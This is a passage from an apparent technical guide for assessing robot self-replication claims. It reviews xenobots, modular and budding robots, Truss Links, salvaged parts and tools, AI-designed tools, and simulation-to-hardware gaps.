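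Xenobots, the clumps of frog cells mentioned earlier, also work with loose parts, and they swim under their own power in a dish of thousands of separate stem cells. As Brown describes it, C-shaped xenobots push these cells into piles, and a large enough pile develops into a new swimming xenobot over a few days. The first parents were less successful. According to a figure caption that Solar Daily reproduces, only one of the offspring in its example built a pile big enough to mature into a second generation.

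The team then used a supercomputer to search for better parent shapes, and it found a C shape, which the researchers compared to Pac-Man. Douglas Blackiston built parents of this shape by hand. Sam Kriegman, the lead author, told TRT World that the line of descent then reached great-great-grandchildren. This is the longest line among the experiments here.

It is less clear what the line inherited. A computer designed the C shape and Blackiston made it by hand, and sweeping cells into a heap does not pass on a plan for it. Better parents gave the line a better start, but they did not pass on their advantage as von Neumann's tape would. The parts are also far more capable than any motor or magnet, since each frog cell already contains the machinery to live and develop. *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, correctly describes the xenobots as self-powered, but that power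 comes with the cells.

The dish matters as much as the Cornell table did. According to the paper's caption, as reported by TRT World, whether the process continues or halts depends on the temperature, the concentration of loose cells, the number and behaviour of the adults, the thickness of the liquid, the shape of the dish and any contamination. Few papers on robots include such a list, and it is the most useful part of this study for an assessor of machines because it identifies the conditions outside which the result no longer applies.

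### A copy that came two years after the headlines

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) presents a design for robots made of the same units they build with. The units are voxels, open frames about 10 centimetres across that weigh 65 grams and carry power and data. A robot is a chain of voxels and motorised joints with a gripper at each end. It moves over a lattice of voxels like an inchworm and carries parts with another gripper, mounted on an extra joint.

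A copy built lying flat on the lattice would stick to it magnetically, so the robot anchors a control unit and a gripper to the lattice and builds outwards from that base. Its own gripper can hold only three kinds of component, so it picks up each wrist joint or extra gripper with one of those components and installs the two parts together. A central computer works out how many robots a job needs, gives each one its tasks and plans its route.

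The MIT team made the components and photographed an assembled robot. The robot copied itself only in a simulation, as the team says plainly in the caption under the sequence of images. The press was less careful. The headline of Popular Science's *These robots can build almost anything* included "clones of themselves". Wessling (2022), in *MIT researchers build swarms of assembling robots*, wrote that the robot could decide to build more robots, although in the paper the central computer makes that decision. Both articles also reported real advances in the voxels, but they misled readers about whether one robot had built another.

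In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024), Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld of the MIT laboratory attributed the gap to the weak magnetic joints that had prevented the earlier robots from reproducing. They replaced the magnetic joint with solder that a heater on the circuit board can melt and let set again. With this joint, one physical robot assembled another.

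The process needed a good deal of help. A person fed in each module at a fixed point, and once the first was in place, someone wired power to the new robot. A central computer planned the robots' movements in advance. Towards the end, the parent could no longer reach the top of its copy, so the unfinished copy bent down to bring the next joint within reach, much as the Cornell cubes had done. Each solder joint took about six minutes to melt and cool, so soldering alone would take about 42 minutes for the seven joints in a chain of eight modules.

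Smith and colleagues also published a failure rate, which is rare in this field. They walked a robot back and forth along a beam, and 7.1% of its steps failed, mostly because the robot could not detect when a step had gone wrong. If failures are independent, the chance of completing ten steps in a row is about 48%, and for thirty steps it is about 11%. This failure rate is only for walking, and the paper reports one demonstration of copying. But a robot that has to walk to fetch parts will have the same problem. The team suggests a simple contact switch to detect failed steps.

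The two robots then worked together to build a small cantilever beam that could hold the weight of one of them, but they did not build a third robot.

Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, written between the two papers, accurately reports that somebody has to make the parts in advance and that the robots cannot build from whatever they find. In the same article, Lipson argues that runaway replication is not an issue while people make the parts. This is right for these machines, but it depends on people supplying the parts, so it would need another look if a robot could find or make its own modules.

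### Robotic Budding

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a demonstration that again starts with scattered parts. The Columbia module consists of two rigid triangular segments connected by two motorised joints, so it can lie flat or fold up. Each end holds five magnets and can attach to either end of another module. The pull between magnets falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the gap cuts it to a sixteenth. The magnets can correct a small misalignment at close range, but something else has to bring the modules that close.

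In this case the operator chose one command at a time in a web browser: step forward, turn left or turn right. A small computer on the operator's desk sent each command to the modules by radio, and the modules regularly reported their status back. No sensor confirmed that a magnetic joint had formed.

The team built two bodies from this design. The "trilobite" has three modules and a short tail, and the "seal" has five modules, including a pair of rear flippers. To reproduce, the seal collected five spare modules one after another. The spares stayed flat until all five had docked, forming a single body of ten modules. They then folded into a second seal while still attached to the first. With one command, the operator started a timed sequence that made the two seals push against each other until the joint between them gave way, while the other joints held. The operator then drove the new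 seal through a few turns to show that it could move. The trilobite went through the same stages with three spares.

The paper expresses this in symbols. Let *O* be the set of *n* modules in the parent, *E* the set of *n* spares, and *R*(*S*) a robot made from the modules in a set *S*. Then the process is

*R*(*O*) + *E* → *R*(*O* ∪ *E*) → *R*(*O*) + *R*(*E*).

The first arrow stands for collection and folding, and the second for separation. The team judges the offspring's structure using a connection graph, which has a dot for each module and a line for each joint. The parent's graph *G*<sub>p</sub>, the offspring's graph *G*<sub>o</sub> and the intended body's graph *G*\* must be isomorphic, meaning that all three have *n* dots and the same pattern of lines. Any module can sit at any dot.

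Requiring the module graphs to match is good practice because other people can check it more reliably than "looks the same". The team acknowledges that a match is necessary but not sufficient, since a flat row of modules and a folded seal can have the same graph. The test is also much weaker for small robots. Three connected modules can form only two patterns, a chain and a triangle, so a match between two trilobites provides almost no information. Five connected modules can form 21 patterns, so the seal is a better test. For both robots, the graph leaves out whether a battery has any charge and whether a joint will survive the next step. The team checked the result by watching, without automated analysis of the graph.

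A second formula tracks where the modules ended up. The paper calls it the module-provenance segregation index:

σ = (number of original modules in the parent + number of acquired modules in the offspring) / 2*n*.

In the demonstrations σ was 1, because the parent kept all its modules and the offspring consisted entirely of new ones. If a seal had swapped one module with its offspring, σ would have been (4 + 4)/10, or 0.8. If a robot split so that each new robot got half of the old modules, σ would be 0.5. A σ of 1 therefore supports calling the process "budding" rather than division. However, σ does not measure who did the assembly. If a student snapped five spare modules together by hand beside an untouched seal, the result would satisfy the graph condition and also have a σ of 1.

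Zhang and colleagues call the workspace unstructured, and it is less structured than one with painted lines and feeding stations. The spares lay scattered, and the paper mentions no fixtures. But every spare was of the right kind, had a charged battery and was ready to receive the operator's radio commands. A broken module or a piece of some other machine would have been useless.

The evidence is thin, and the paper describes itself as a preliminary demonstration. The team recorded the number of dockings and the collection time for each trial, but the paper gives no collection times beyond those for the single success with each body, and no count of failed attempts. The team is preparing a fuller study with more trials, sensors in place of the operator, and an attempt at the second generation, which is still untested. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that the mechanical design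 permits a full cycle of collection, folding and separation when a person makes the decisions.

### The scores

A dash means that the accounts cited above leave the point open. The 2022 scores describe the simulated design.

| Machine | Parts | Surroundings | Decisions | Energy | Fertility | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins line-following robot, 2003 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
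| Cornell cubes, 2005 and 2007 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Griffith's tiles, 2005 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Xenobots, 2021 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |
| MIT voxel robots, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT soldered robots, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Columbia budding robots, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in each row should not be added up, because xenobots would come first, and they are the least like a machine that anyone could build from metal. The columns are more informative. No demonstration scores 2 for parts, surroundings or energy. Among the machines made of motors and electronics, those that fetch parts under program control collect them from fixed points. Where the parts are scattered, either a shaking table provides the motion or a person steers. None of these machines finds scattered parts, decides what to do with them and moves under its own power in the same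 demonstration.

The electromechanical machines' scores have not risen with time either. None of the later machines scores higher than the 2003 robot on fertility or trials, though the Cornell cubes equal it on fertility. This is weak evidence that the field has stalled, because the later teams had other goals. The MIT group wanted structures that can bear a load, and the Columbia group wanted one module that could form several bodies. The sample is also small, at seven rows, and biased toward good results because it was drawn from published successes.

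Equal scores also do not imply equal difficulty. A camera and a controller could plausibly replace Columbia's operator, which would raise the decisions score from 0 to 1 or 2. Raising the parts score is harder because the machine would have to do without supplied motors, batteries and processors, which leads to the closure problem. An assessor should therefore expect the decisions score to change first, and should not assume that a machine with a high score there depends less on its suppliers. The engineering teams all gave their machines purpose-made parts, so these experiments do not show what a robot could do with parts made for something else.

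## Finding out what a robot can do with salvaged parts and tools

Salvage could completely change a closure account, because a robot that cannot make motors, batteries or processors could still keep building for as long as it found them in scrap.

### From scrap to a working part

Suppose a robot needs a motor and finds a discarded office printer. It has to complete seven steps before it can use the motor.

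| Step | What the robot has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice the printer and get to it | The motor is hidden inside a closed case |
| Identify | Work out the kind of motor, its voltage and which wire does what | Two kinds of motor look alike, or the printer still belongs to someone |
| Test | Run the motor under load and measure the current | It spins freely but stalls as soon as it has to push |
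| Remove | Open the case, undo the screws and free the wires | Screws strip, plastic clips snap or the shaft bends |
| Adapt | Fit a bracket and supply the right voltage and signals | The robot's electronics cannot drive this kind of motor |
| Join | Fix the motor firmly enough to carry its load | Vibration works the joint loose |
| Recalibrate | Measure the motor's speed, direction and limits, and correct the control program | The limb swings too far or the wrong way |

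A robot can test some motors in place, but it has to remove others before testing them, and removing a motor that turns out to be bad wastes effort.

Testing salvaged parts is harder than it may seem. A worn lithium cell may show a healthy 3.7 volts when nothing is drawing power from it. If its internal resistance has risen to 0.3 ohms, drawing 5 amps lowers the voltage by 1.5 volts, and a robot that relied on the first reading may shut down at its first hard movement. Even if just one in ten of the motors that pass the robot's test is faulty, a robot with eight motors has only a 43% chance of containing no faulty ones. A stricter test would help, but it would also reject more good motors, so the robot would have to search through more scrap.

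For each step, an assessor can ask whether the robot did it, a person did it, or the part's design made it unnecessary.

### Columbia's Truss Links

*Robot Metabolism*, Columbia's study of robots that grow by taking in other robots' parts, appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2025. It sets two criteria for robot metabolism. First, a robot must grow using only its own abilities, with no active physical support from any outside system except robots made of the same components. Second, it can take in only energy and material, and the material must consist of robots or robot parts, with no new types of component.

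Both criteria allow more help than they seem to. They exclude only "active" support, so the experimenters may set up ramps, ledges and obstacles, and only "physical" support, so a person may make every decision. The ban on new types of component rules out most scrap, so a robot could meet both criteria and still be unable to use a printer motor.

Each Truss Link is 28 centimetres long, weighs 280 grams and can extend to 43 centimetres. Two small linear motors push out its ends, and it carries its own microcontroller, Wi-Fi antenna and batteries. The materials for each link cost more than $200. Each end holds a magnetic sphere that rotates freely, so when two links come close, the spheres turn until they attract each other. This lets links join at many angles without precise alignment. To detach, a link retracts its motor fully, which pulls the magnet back inside its shell. Pulling two connectors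 apart takes about 13.7 newtons. A six-link robot weighs about 16.5 newtons, so it is too heavy to hang from a single connection.

The main experiment used seven links on a carpeted course about four metres long, with slopes, a ledge and a weighted cardboard cylinder. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three links joined to form a triangle, and three others formed a three-pointed star. The triangle then connected to the star, making a flat shape that the team calls a diamond-with-tail. This shape crawled off the ledge, leaned against the cylinder and folded until its tail met its tip, forming a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

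The operator controlled every physical run with a keyboard, either moving selected motors or starting a prepared sequence of movements. Folding the robot into a tetrahedron was hard to learn because the tail is attached at only one point and swings about. Over 37 attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet while the operator practised. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

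The experiment tested few of the seven steps of salvage. The operator found the spare link, and nobody had to identify or adapt it because it was the same as all the others. According to the supplement to *Robot Metabolism*, the control program waits for every link, including the "found" one lying loose on the course, to connect by radio before it accepts any commands. It then numbers the links by their identification codes, so the operator can work out in advance where each one should go.

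### How much the walking stick helped

Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* reports that the added link increased the tetrahedron's downhill speed by more than 66.5%. The team measured this on a 10° slope. The study also gives the distance that each shape covered in one crawling cycle, in body lengths, with the standard deviation:

| Shape | Simulated | Real | Real as a share of simulated |
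|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.355 ± 0.001 | 0.207 ± 0.028 | 58% |
| Triangle | 0.338 ± 0.045 | 0.057 ± 0.017 | 17% |
| Tetrahedron | 0.327 ± 0.016 | 0.267 ± 0.006 | 82% |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 0.387 ± 0.240 | 0.198 ± 0.149 | 51% |

The real tetrahedron moved 66.5% faster with the stick than without it, at 0.0124 body lengths per second instead of 0.0074, or about 18 centimetres a minute instead of 11. It was faster only because each cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36, since it covered less ground per cycle with the stick.

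The extra speed made the robot less predictable. With the stick, the standard deviation was three quarters of the average, partly because the robot tends to turn away from the direction of the slope. The team also left out video sequences in which a robot got stuck or crawled off the course, so the 66.5% describes successful downhill walking. Someone who needs the robot to reach a particular place might prefer the one without the stick.

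The simulation also ranked the shapes in the wrong order. It put the plain tetrahedron last for distance per cycle, but on the carpet it came first. It rated the triangle almost as highly as the single link, but the real triangle covered only about a sixth of its simulated distance. A robot that chose its next body by simulating the options could therefore have picked a worse one. The team attributes most of the difference in speed to friction and surface texture. The next section covers such causes more generally.

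### Two thousand random runs

Because a practised operator can make assembly look easier than it is, the team used simulation to measure how often the same shapes form by chance. It ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, placing links at random on the first part of the course and sending random commands to their motors. The diamond-with-tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs. The team notes that this rate depends on where the links started, which it chose to match the physical experiment. A triangle and a star existed at the same time in only 9.2% of runs, so most of the diamonds did not form the way the operator made them. No tetrahedron formed in any run.

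The team still concluded that more runs and more simulated time would have produced one. Its reason was that an operator had succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last change to the course. It also suggested that Truss Links could "grow" on their own even if they acted randomly.

This may be strictly true, since almost any sequence of commands has some chance of coming up, but that chance can be far too small to matter. The operator's success shows that the links can physically reach the shape. It is little evidence of how often random commands would get them there, because the operator could see the robot and correct its movements. Suppose the fold takes ten correct commands in a row, and at each point one command in eight is correct. A practised operator might manage this one time in six, but random commands would succeed about once in a billion tries.

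The simulations set only an upper limit on how often a tetrahedron forms. None formed in 2,000 runs, so the true rate is probably below 0.15% per run, or about one in 670, at the 95% confidence level. A rate of one in a billion, or zero, would fit the result just as well. The diamond-with-tail, the stage before the tetrahedron, appeared in about 886 runs. None of those produced a tetrahedron, although some of the diamonds may have formed too late to fold.

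The simulated magnets add to the uncertainty. According to the supplement to *Robot Metabolism*, the simulation ignores magnetic polarity and exaggerates the force where more than two connectors meet. Three connectors meet at each corner of a tetrahedron, so the exaggerated force should have helped hold tetrahedra together, but it may also have kept links stuck in flat shapes.

Instead of adding random runs, the team could settle the question more efficiently by starting each simulation with a diamond-with-tail already at the ledge and counting how many fold. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that flat shapes form by chance in simulation, but not that three-dimensional robots do.

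### Repairing one robot and raising another

When a Truss Link's battery runs low, its software makes it contract fully and release its magnets. To test this as a form of repair, the team had a tetrahedron replace the link it used as a walking stick with a spare. The old link ran its release sequence, dropped off and rolled away down the slope. The tetrahedron then toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare, and was walking with it a little over six minutes after the test began.

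The robot replaced a part, but the "dead" link still had working motors and enough charge to let go. A link with a jammed motor or a completely flat battery could not release itself. The slope also helped by carrying the old link away.

In another test, the team drove three flat shapes off a 30-centimetre ledge so that they broke apart on landing. Each shape re-formed at least once. *Robot Metabolism* also reports "several" failures but doesn't give an exact number, so the success rate is unknown.

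One robot also helped assemble another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform above a star and a triangle that were joined at one point. It reached down through a slot and lifted that point until the star's two free ends could shuffle across and connect to the triangle, completing a second tetrahedron. The upper robot had to rest its stick against the edge of the slot because its magnet could not hold the full weight.

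The team ran 61 trials, changing the set-up as it went. After the last change, 3 out of 10 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Common causes of failure were operator error, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections.

This is the closest the study comes to one robot building another of its kind. However, the new tetrahedron had no walking stick, the tool its helper had used to lift it. It would need to pick up a seventh link before it could help a third robot, and the study reports no case of this.

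### Standard modules and unsorted scrap

The Columbia team argues that robots can adapt their bodies in an open-ended way only if designers build them from a small set of simple modules, which it compares to the roughly 20 amino acids that make up proteins. The comparison leaves out digestion, which lets an animal eat almost any protein by breaking it down into amino acids. Truss Links cannot turn another machine into Truss Links.

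Whether this matters depends on where the robots work. Philippe Wyder, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that the first uses would be in fields such as disaster recovery and space exploration. In a collapsed building, a robot would find plenty of material but no Truss Links. At a remote base where every machine came from one supplier, the owner could insist on common modules, and a broken rover would then be a useful source of spare parts.

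Researchers at the University of Tokyo built walking robots from found tree branches. According to UST Media, they laser-scanned and weighed the branches, then simplified the shapes so that a computer could simulate them. They also modelled the servos, which are small motors that turn to a commanded angle. A program learned to move each simulated body by trial and error, and the researchers then tried the movements on a real one. C4ISRNET's *Will future combat speak softly and just be a big stick* (2019) reports that the method works for several arrangements of irregular parts, though there are limits to how irregular they can be.

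*Sticks Transformed Into Mobile Robots Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions some manual adjustment to avoid movements that might break the robot. Arduino (2019), whose circuit board controlled the servos, adds that the robots used a tether and a separate power supply, and that one of them had more trouble in a forest than indoors. People found, scanned and joined the branches. The software recalibrated by learning to move a body that nobody had designed for walking. This ability is valuable for a salvaging robot, but the branches served only as limbs, and the motors were ordinary bought ones.

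*XR-penter* (2025), a paper on designing with scrap wood, cites work by Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues (2023) on robotic excavation and dry-stone building with materials from the site. A dry-stone wall has no mortar, so its strength depends mainly on how the stones fit together. A robot can get most of the information it needs about a stone by scanning its shape and weighing it. A motor is much harder to salvage, because its exterior may not show whether its windings have burnt out or what signals it needs. An assessor should therefore treat salvage of structural material and salvage of working components as separate claims, since success with branches or rubble is weak evidence that a robot could find its own motors.

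Some scrap parts are standardised, though. Many laptop batteries and power tools contain the same kind of cylindrical lithium cell, 18 millimetres across and 65 millimetres long. A robot that could extract, test and use just that one type of cell would have a large supply in any city. A robot is likely to salvage parts like this first, so it is worth checking which critical imports in the closure account are made by the million to one standard.

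### Taking machines apart

Removal is the step industry has the most experience with. Apple's Daisy, for example, is a robotic line that takes apart old iPhones for recycling. Its task is easier because every phone of a given model left the factory with the same screws in the same places. Robots in recycling plants handle a greater variety of objects, but they mostly sort waste by material, so they don't need to keep parts in working order.

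Disassembly for reuse is harder than either of these. It is also harder than reversing the assembly steps, because products change during use. Screws rust, owners replace parts, and dirt covers labels. Manufacturers also often join parts with glue or one-way clips that were never meant to be undone. The robot must apply enough force to free a part without breaking it, and it may start a fire if it punctures a lithium battery. A claim about robotic disassembly should therefore include how many product models the robot handled, how worn they were, and what share of the parts still worked afterwards.

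The Truss Links avoid all of this because their magnets release on command. The experiments also leave out the problem of permission, since every link on the course was there to be used. Outside a laboratory, an abandoned bicycle can look the same as a parked one, so a robot may identify a motor correctly and still be wrong to take it.

### Joining parts and making tools with hot glue

A team at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, gave a robot arm a hot-glue gun for making objects and attaching them to itself. In the team's 2012 demonstration, the arm made a cup to carry water. Ackerman's *This Robot Makes Its Own Custom Tools Out of Glue* describes the steps. The arm laid down the base and sides in layers, which took about half an hour, and then made a small bar nearby. It melted one end of the bar onto itself with a heating element, glued the other end to the cup, and pulled both off the work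 surface.

Press reports differed on how much of this the robot did by itself. Popular Science's *Equipped With a Hot Glue Gun, New Robot Builds Its Own Custom Tools* (2012) reported that it performed all the tasks autonomously, while Engadget's *Robot uses glue gun to make tools, hopes to ace Survival Skills* said it built the cup only under human direction. Ackerman's account reconciles them. The robot carried out the movements without help, but people had planned them because it had no sensors to see its surroundings, and it did not work out for itself that it needed a cup.

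The team later used the same method to lengthen the arm (Brodbeck and Iida, 2015, *An extendible reconfigurable robot based on hot melt adhesives*). The arm glued identical wooden cubes into a stack and attached the stack to itself. In one experiment, it also made a flexible gripper out of glue, fixed it to the end of a three-cube stack, and picked up a plastic box with it. A person programmed the structure and the steps, and the controller had the cubes' positions in advance.

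The paper's most useful data for salvage are its measurements of how well the glue sticks to different materials. In its model, a round spot of glue of diameter *d* holds a stiff arm of length *l* out to the side. If we ignore the weight of the arm and the small shear stress, the largest force that the tip can carry is

*F* = σ*d*³ / 6*l*,

where σ is the strength of the bond. For a 20-millimetre spot and a 20-centimetre arm, this gives 10 newtons on fir wood, 2 on ordinary steel and 1.3 on stone. The measured strengths are lower bounds, so the real joints may hold more. Even so, a robot that glued a scrap steel bracket as if it were wood could overload the joint five times over.

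Dirt would weaken the glue's grip further. In the 2012 demonstration, the team put a thin film of oil on the work surface to keep the glue from sticking too much, and old machine parts often have an oily film too. Brodbeck and Iida report that the bond also becomes about a thousand times weaker as it warms from 25 to 80 °C. This lets the robot undo a joint by heating it, but it also means a joint beside a hot motor could fail.

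*Mechanics and energetics in tool manufacture and use* (Wang, Brodbeck and Iida, 2014) points out that making tools also uses energy. Toolmaking therefore belongs in the closure account, as does the glue gun.

### Tools that software chooses or designs

The survey *Robot tool use* distinguishes tool selection, choosing the most suitable of several objects, from tool manufacturing, combining materials or modifying a tool. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on both. According to Machine Design's *Teaching robots to build and use tools*, their robot received a set of parts and an instruction to make a particular tool. It examined the shape of each part and how the parts might attach. It had learned from everyday objects that, for example, a hollow shape can hold liquid.

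*Tool Macgyvering* (Nair, Shrivatsav and Chernova, 2020) added a choice between using an available object as a substitute and building a tool from parts. The system constructed working tools with 96.67% accuracy and made the right choice 83.33% of the time. These are good results for the adapting and joining steps, but they do not cover the search for parts, because the robot worked from objects that were already available.

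More recent systems design tools from scratch, using vision-language models, which are AI models that work with both images and text. *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to propose tools for a robot arm together with the movements for using them. A simulator scored each tool and its movements, and the model altered or combined the best designs over several rounds. On 12 simulated tasks, the results scored on average 64.7% better than tools that a model produced from people's written descriptions. They also scored 24.3% better than ordinary human-made tools, which the team tested on four of the tasks.

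The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the designs that people described did not go through the rounds of improvement. Some of the 64.7% may come from the search rather than from better ideas. The model also received the source code of each simulated scene, whereas a robot in a scrapyard would have to build its own description of the scene from its sensors.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RobotSmith*, went on to test designs on hardware. One AI agent proposed a tool, and another criticised pictures of the design until it had no more objections. The system then adjusted the tool's dimensions and the robot's movements together, trying 20 variations in each of 50 rounds of simulation. Across nine simulated tasks, the average success rate was 50%, compared with 2.8% for the bare gripper and 11.1% for tools picked from a library of existing objects. The rate ranged from 25%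 on a dough-shaping task to 87.5% on an object-lifting task.

Tools made for human hands often suit robots badly, which helps to explain the library's low score. Lin and colleagues give the example of a rolling pin, which is hard for a robot arm to handle, whereas a flat board with a handle flattens dough well enough. The team 3D-printed selected tools, and a real robot used them to make a pancake, from shaping the dough to adding sesame seeds.

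Both AI agents ran on o3-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, so the 50% is better read as a minimum than as a maximum. However, the printer belonged to the laboratory and people defined what counted as success, so the result does not show that robots can now equip themselves. The RoboBuilder agents of 2026, described at the start, also relied on a 3D printer to make the pieces they designed. For now, AI models seem to be better at designing tools than robots are at making them.

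### Changing a gripper for a cutter

Most robots that use several tools pick them up from a rack with an automatic tool changer, rather than making or finding them. One half of the changer stays on the end of the arm, and each tool has a matching half. The arm lines up the two halves and locks them together, often with compressed air, and contacts in the joint carry power and signals. Factories have used these changers for decades. They work well because each tool has a fixed place in the rack and the controller has a record of its weight, length and shape.

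If the robot has made or salvaged the tool, someone or something must create that record first. If the recorded weight is wrong, the arm may sag, or it may stop because the tool's weight registers as a collision. If the recorded length is wrong, the tip of the tool will not be where the controller calculates it to be.

An accurate record still does not make the new tool safe. Suppose a small arm with a soft-padded gripper works beside people. Its software stops it when it meets a force of 100 newtons, and the assessor has judged that a push of that size from the pads would cause a bruise at worst. Each pad measures 20 by 20 millimetres, so the pressure is 0.25 newtons per square millimetre. If the robot swaps the gripper for a blade 50 millimetres long, with an edge 0.02 millimetres wide, the same force acts on one square millimetre and the pressure is 400 times as high. The software still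 stops the arm at 100 newtons, but that limit no longer protects the people working beside it.

Other parts of the assessment fail as well. If the blade sticks out 15 centimetres further than the gripper, the robot may now be able to reach people who were standing out of range. The requirements for stopping also change. The assessor may have asked for a gripper that stays closed when it loses power, so that it doesn't drop what it is holding, but a powered saw can keep spinning after the arm has stopped. The assessor also needs to recheck the objects in the workspace, since a battery that was harmless to lift can catch fire if the robot cuts it. For reasons like these, safety standards treat the tool as part of the machine under assessment.

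A robot that designs its own tools could make this change without anyone asking for a blade. One of the tasks Lin and colleagues set was to cut dough, and a tool that cuts dough may cut other things. Their examples of the critic's checks cover whether the parts connect, whether the robot can grasp the tool, and whether the tool is long enough to keep the gripper out of water. The user would have to add a check on what the tool could do to a bystander.

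The cutter also lets the robot salvage more than the loose parts it could take with a gripper. It can cut cables, straps and plastic housings to remove components from machines that are still in use. The assessor then has to revise the closure account as well as the hazard assessment, because the robot's supply now includes parts it couldn't remove before.

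## Checking that an ability shown in simulation holds on hardware

On carpet, the triangle of Truss Links covered only about a sixth of its simulated distance per cycle. An assessor who has nothing but simulated results needs some idea of how large such a shortfall could be. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish between two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in how well the same robot, with the same control program, does in each:

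*G* = |*J*<sub>sim</sub> − *J*<sub>real</sub>|,

where *J* is the robot's average score on a task. The two gaps can differ greatly in size. A simulator may get the friction of a floor badly wrong without affecting the score of a robot that grips well on any floor. The assessor therefore has to measure the performance gap for each task, and cannot judge it from how realistic the simulation looks.

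### Where the gap comes from

Simulators simplify contact so they can run quickly. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that many let objects touch only at points, or treat surfaces as springs. Real materials deform under pressure, and real friction changes with sliding speed, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on hardware.

Real parts also vary in size. A simulated 10-millimetre peg usually measures exactly 10 millimetres, but a real one may be slightly too thick for its hole. Small errors in size build up along a structure. If each of 100 parts in a row has a random error of about 0.1 millimetres, the far end will typically be out of place by about 1 millimetre. If a badly adjusted printer makes every part 0.1 millimetres too long, the far end will be out of place by 10 millimetres.

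Delay matters because the robot moves while its controller waits for data. An arm travelling at 20 centimetres a second moves a centimetre in the 50 milliseconds it takes to respond to a camera image. Sensor noise and backlash, the slack between gears, add to the error. Wear increases the slack, so a simulator that matched the robot when it was new may not match it a year later. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulators rarely model batteries, although a motor produces less torque when the voltage drops.

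The simulator may also count the wrong thing as success. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of an insertion that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture. In self-assembly, a program might likewise record a joint as made as soon as two connectors are close enough. An assessor should ask what the exact rule is and whether it includes any test of the joint's strength.

### Why assembly suffers most

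If an assembly robot leaves a connector half seated, every part it adds later depends on that faulty connection, whereas a walking robot whose foot slips may lose a few centimetres and carry on. Assembly also consists almost entirely of contact, which simulators handle worst.

Small errors in a simulator's success rate then multiply. If each joint succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of making all *n* joints correctly is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>:

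| Success per joint | 10 joints | 100 joints | 1,000 joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a simulator predicts a 99.9% success rate for each joint and the hardware achieves 99%, the chance of a complete copy of a robot with 100 joints falls from 90% to 37%.

Retrying helps a great deal if the robot can detect its failures. If it notices every failed joint and can try once more, a 99% success rate per attempt becomes 99.99% per joint, and the chance of completing 100 joints rises to 99%. If it notices only nine failures in ten, the chance is about 90%. A simulator has the exact position of every part, so a simulated robot can detect a bad joint perfectly unless the developer withholds that information. A real robot needs a sensor to detect bad joints, and the Columbia budding robots lacked one.

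Real failures are often not independent. A bent gripper may spoil ten joints in a row, then spoil none for a week after someone straightens it. This clustering makes a perfect run more likely than the table suggests, but a retry with the same bent gripper may fail for the same reason.

### How evolution exploits a simulator's mistakes

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack ran the best-known early test of simulated designs on hardware, reported in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) describes the bodies as bars and linear actuators, controlled by artificial neurons. An evolutionary program kept a population of 200 designs, scored each by how far it moved in simulation, and made altered copies of the better ones over hundreds of generations. A 3D printer then made the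 bodies of three winners, and people snapped in the motors.

All three robots moved. The slowest in simulation covered about 38 centimetres there and the same distance on the table, after an adjustment for the printed robot's smaller size. On the table, the second covered about 22 centimetres instead of the simulated 60, and the third about 23 instead of 85. The design with the lowest simulated score was therefore the best on hardware. Lipson and Pollack attributed the shortfalls to the limbs slipping on the surface, which the simulator had not modelled realistically.

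Searching for designs in simulation makes it more likely that an ability will fail to hold on hardware. A design's simulated score combines its real ability with the simulator's error, so a program that picks the highest score tends to pick designs whose scores the error has raised. If 200 designs have equal real ability and the simulator's random errors are typically 10%, the top scorer will seem about 27% better than it is. An evolutionary program repeats this selection every generation, so it can end up with a body that depends on a mistake in the simulator's physics. A result from a long search therefore needs more checking on hardware than the same result from a design drawn by hand.

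### Measuring the hardware and varying the physics

The most direct remedy is to tune the simulator to the robot. Engineers send identical commands to the real arm and the simulated one, record both movements, and adjust the simulated friction, damping and motor settings until the paths agree. They should then compare the two arms on movements not used for tuning, because a simulator with many adjustable settings can match a few movements even when those settings are wrong.

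*X2Real* (2026), from the robot company X Square Robot, describes tuning simulated arms until they stayed within millimetres of the real ones. That is close enough for putting fruit in a bowl, but a peg may fit its hole with only a tenth of a millimetre to spare. The simulated objects also need accurate physical properties, which developers don't always measure. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI model assign each object's mass and friction.

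Some properties are impossible to measure in advance, such as the friction of ground that the robot has not reached. Domain randomisation deals with these by training the control program over randomly varied physics:

1. The engineers choose a range for each uncertain property.
2. At the start of every practice run, the simulator draws a new value from each range.
3. The training rewards programs that succeed across many runs, so a program gains little by relying on one exact value.
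4. The engineers load the finished program onto the real robot and test it without further training.

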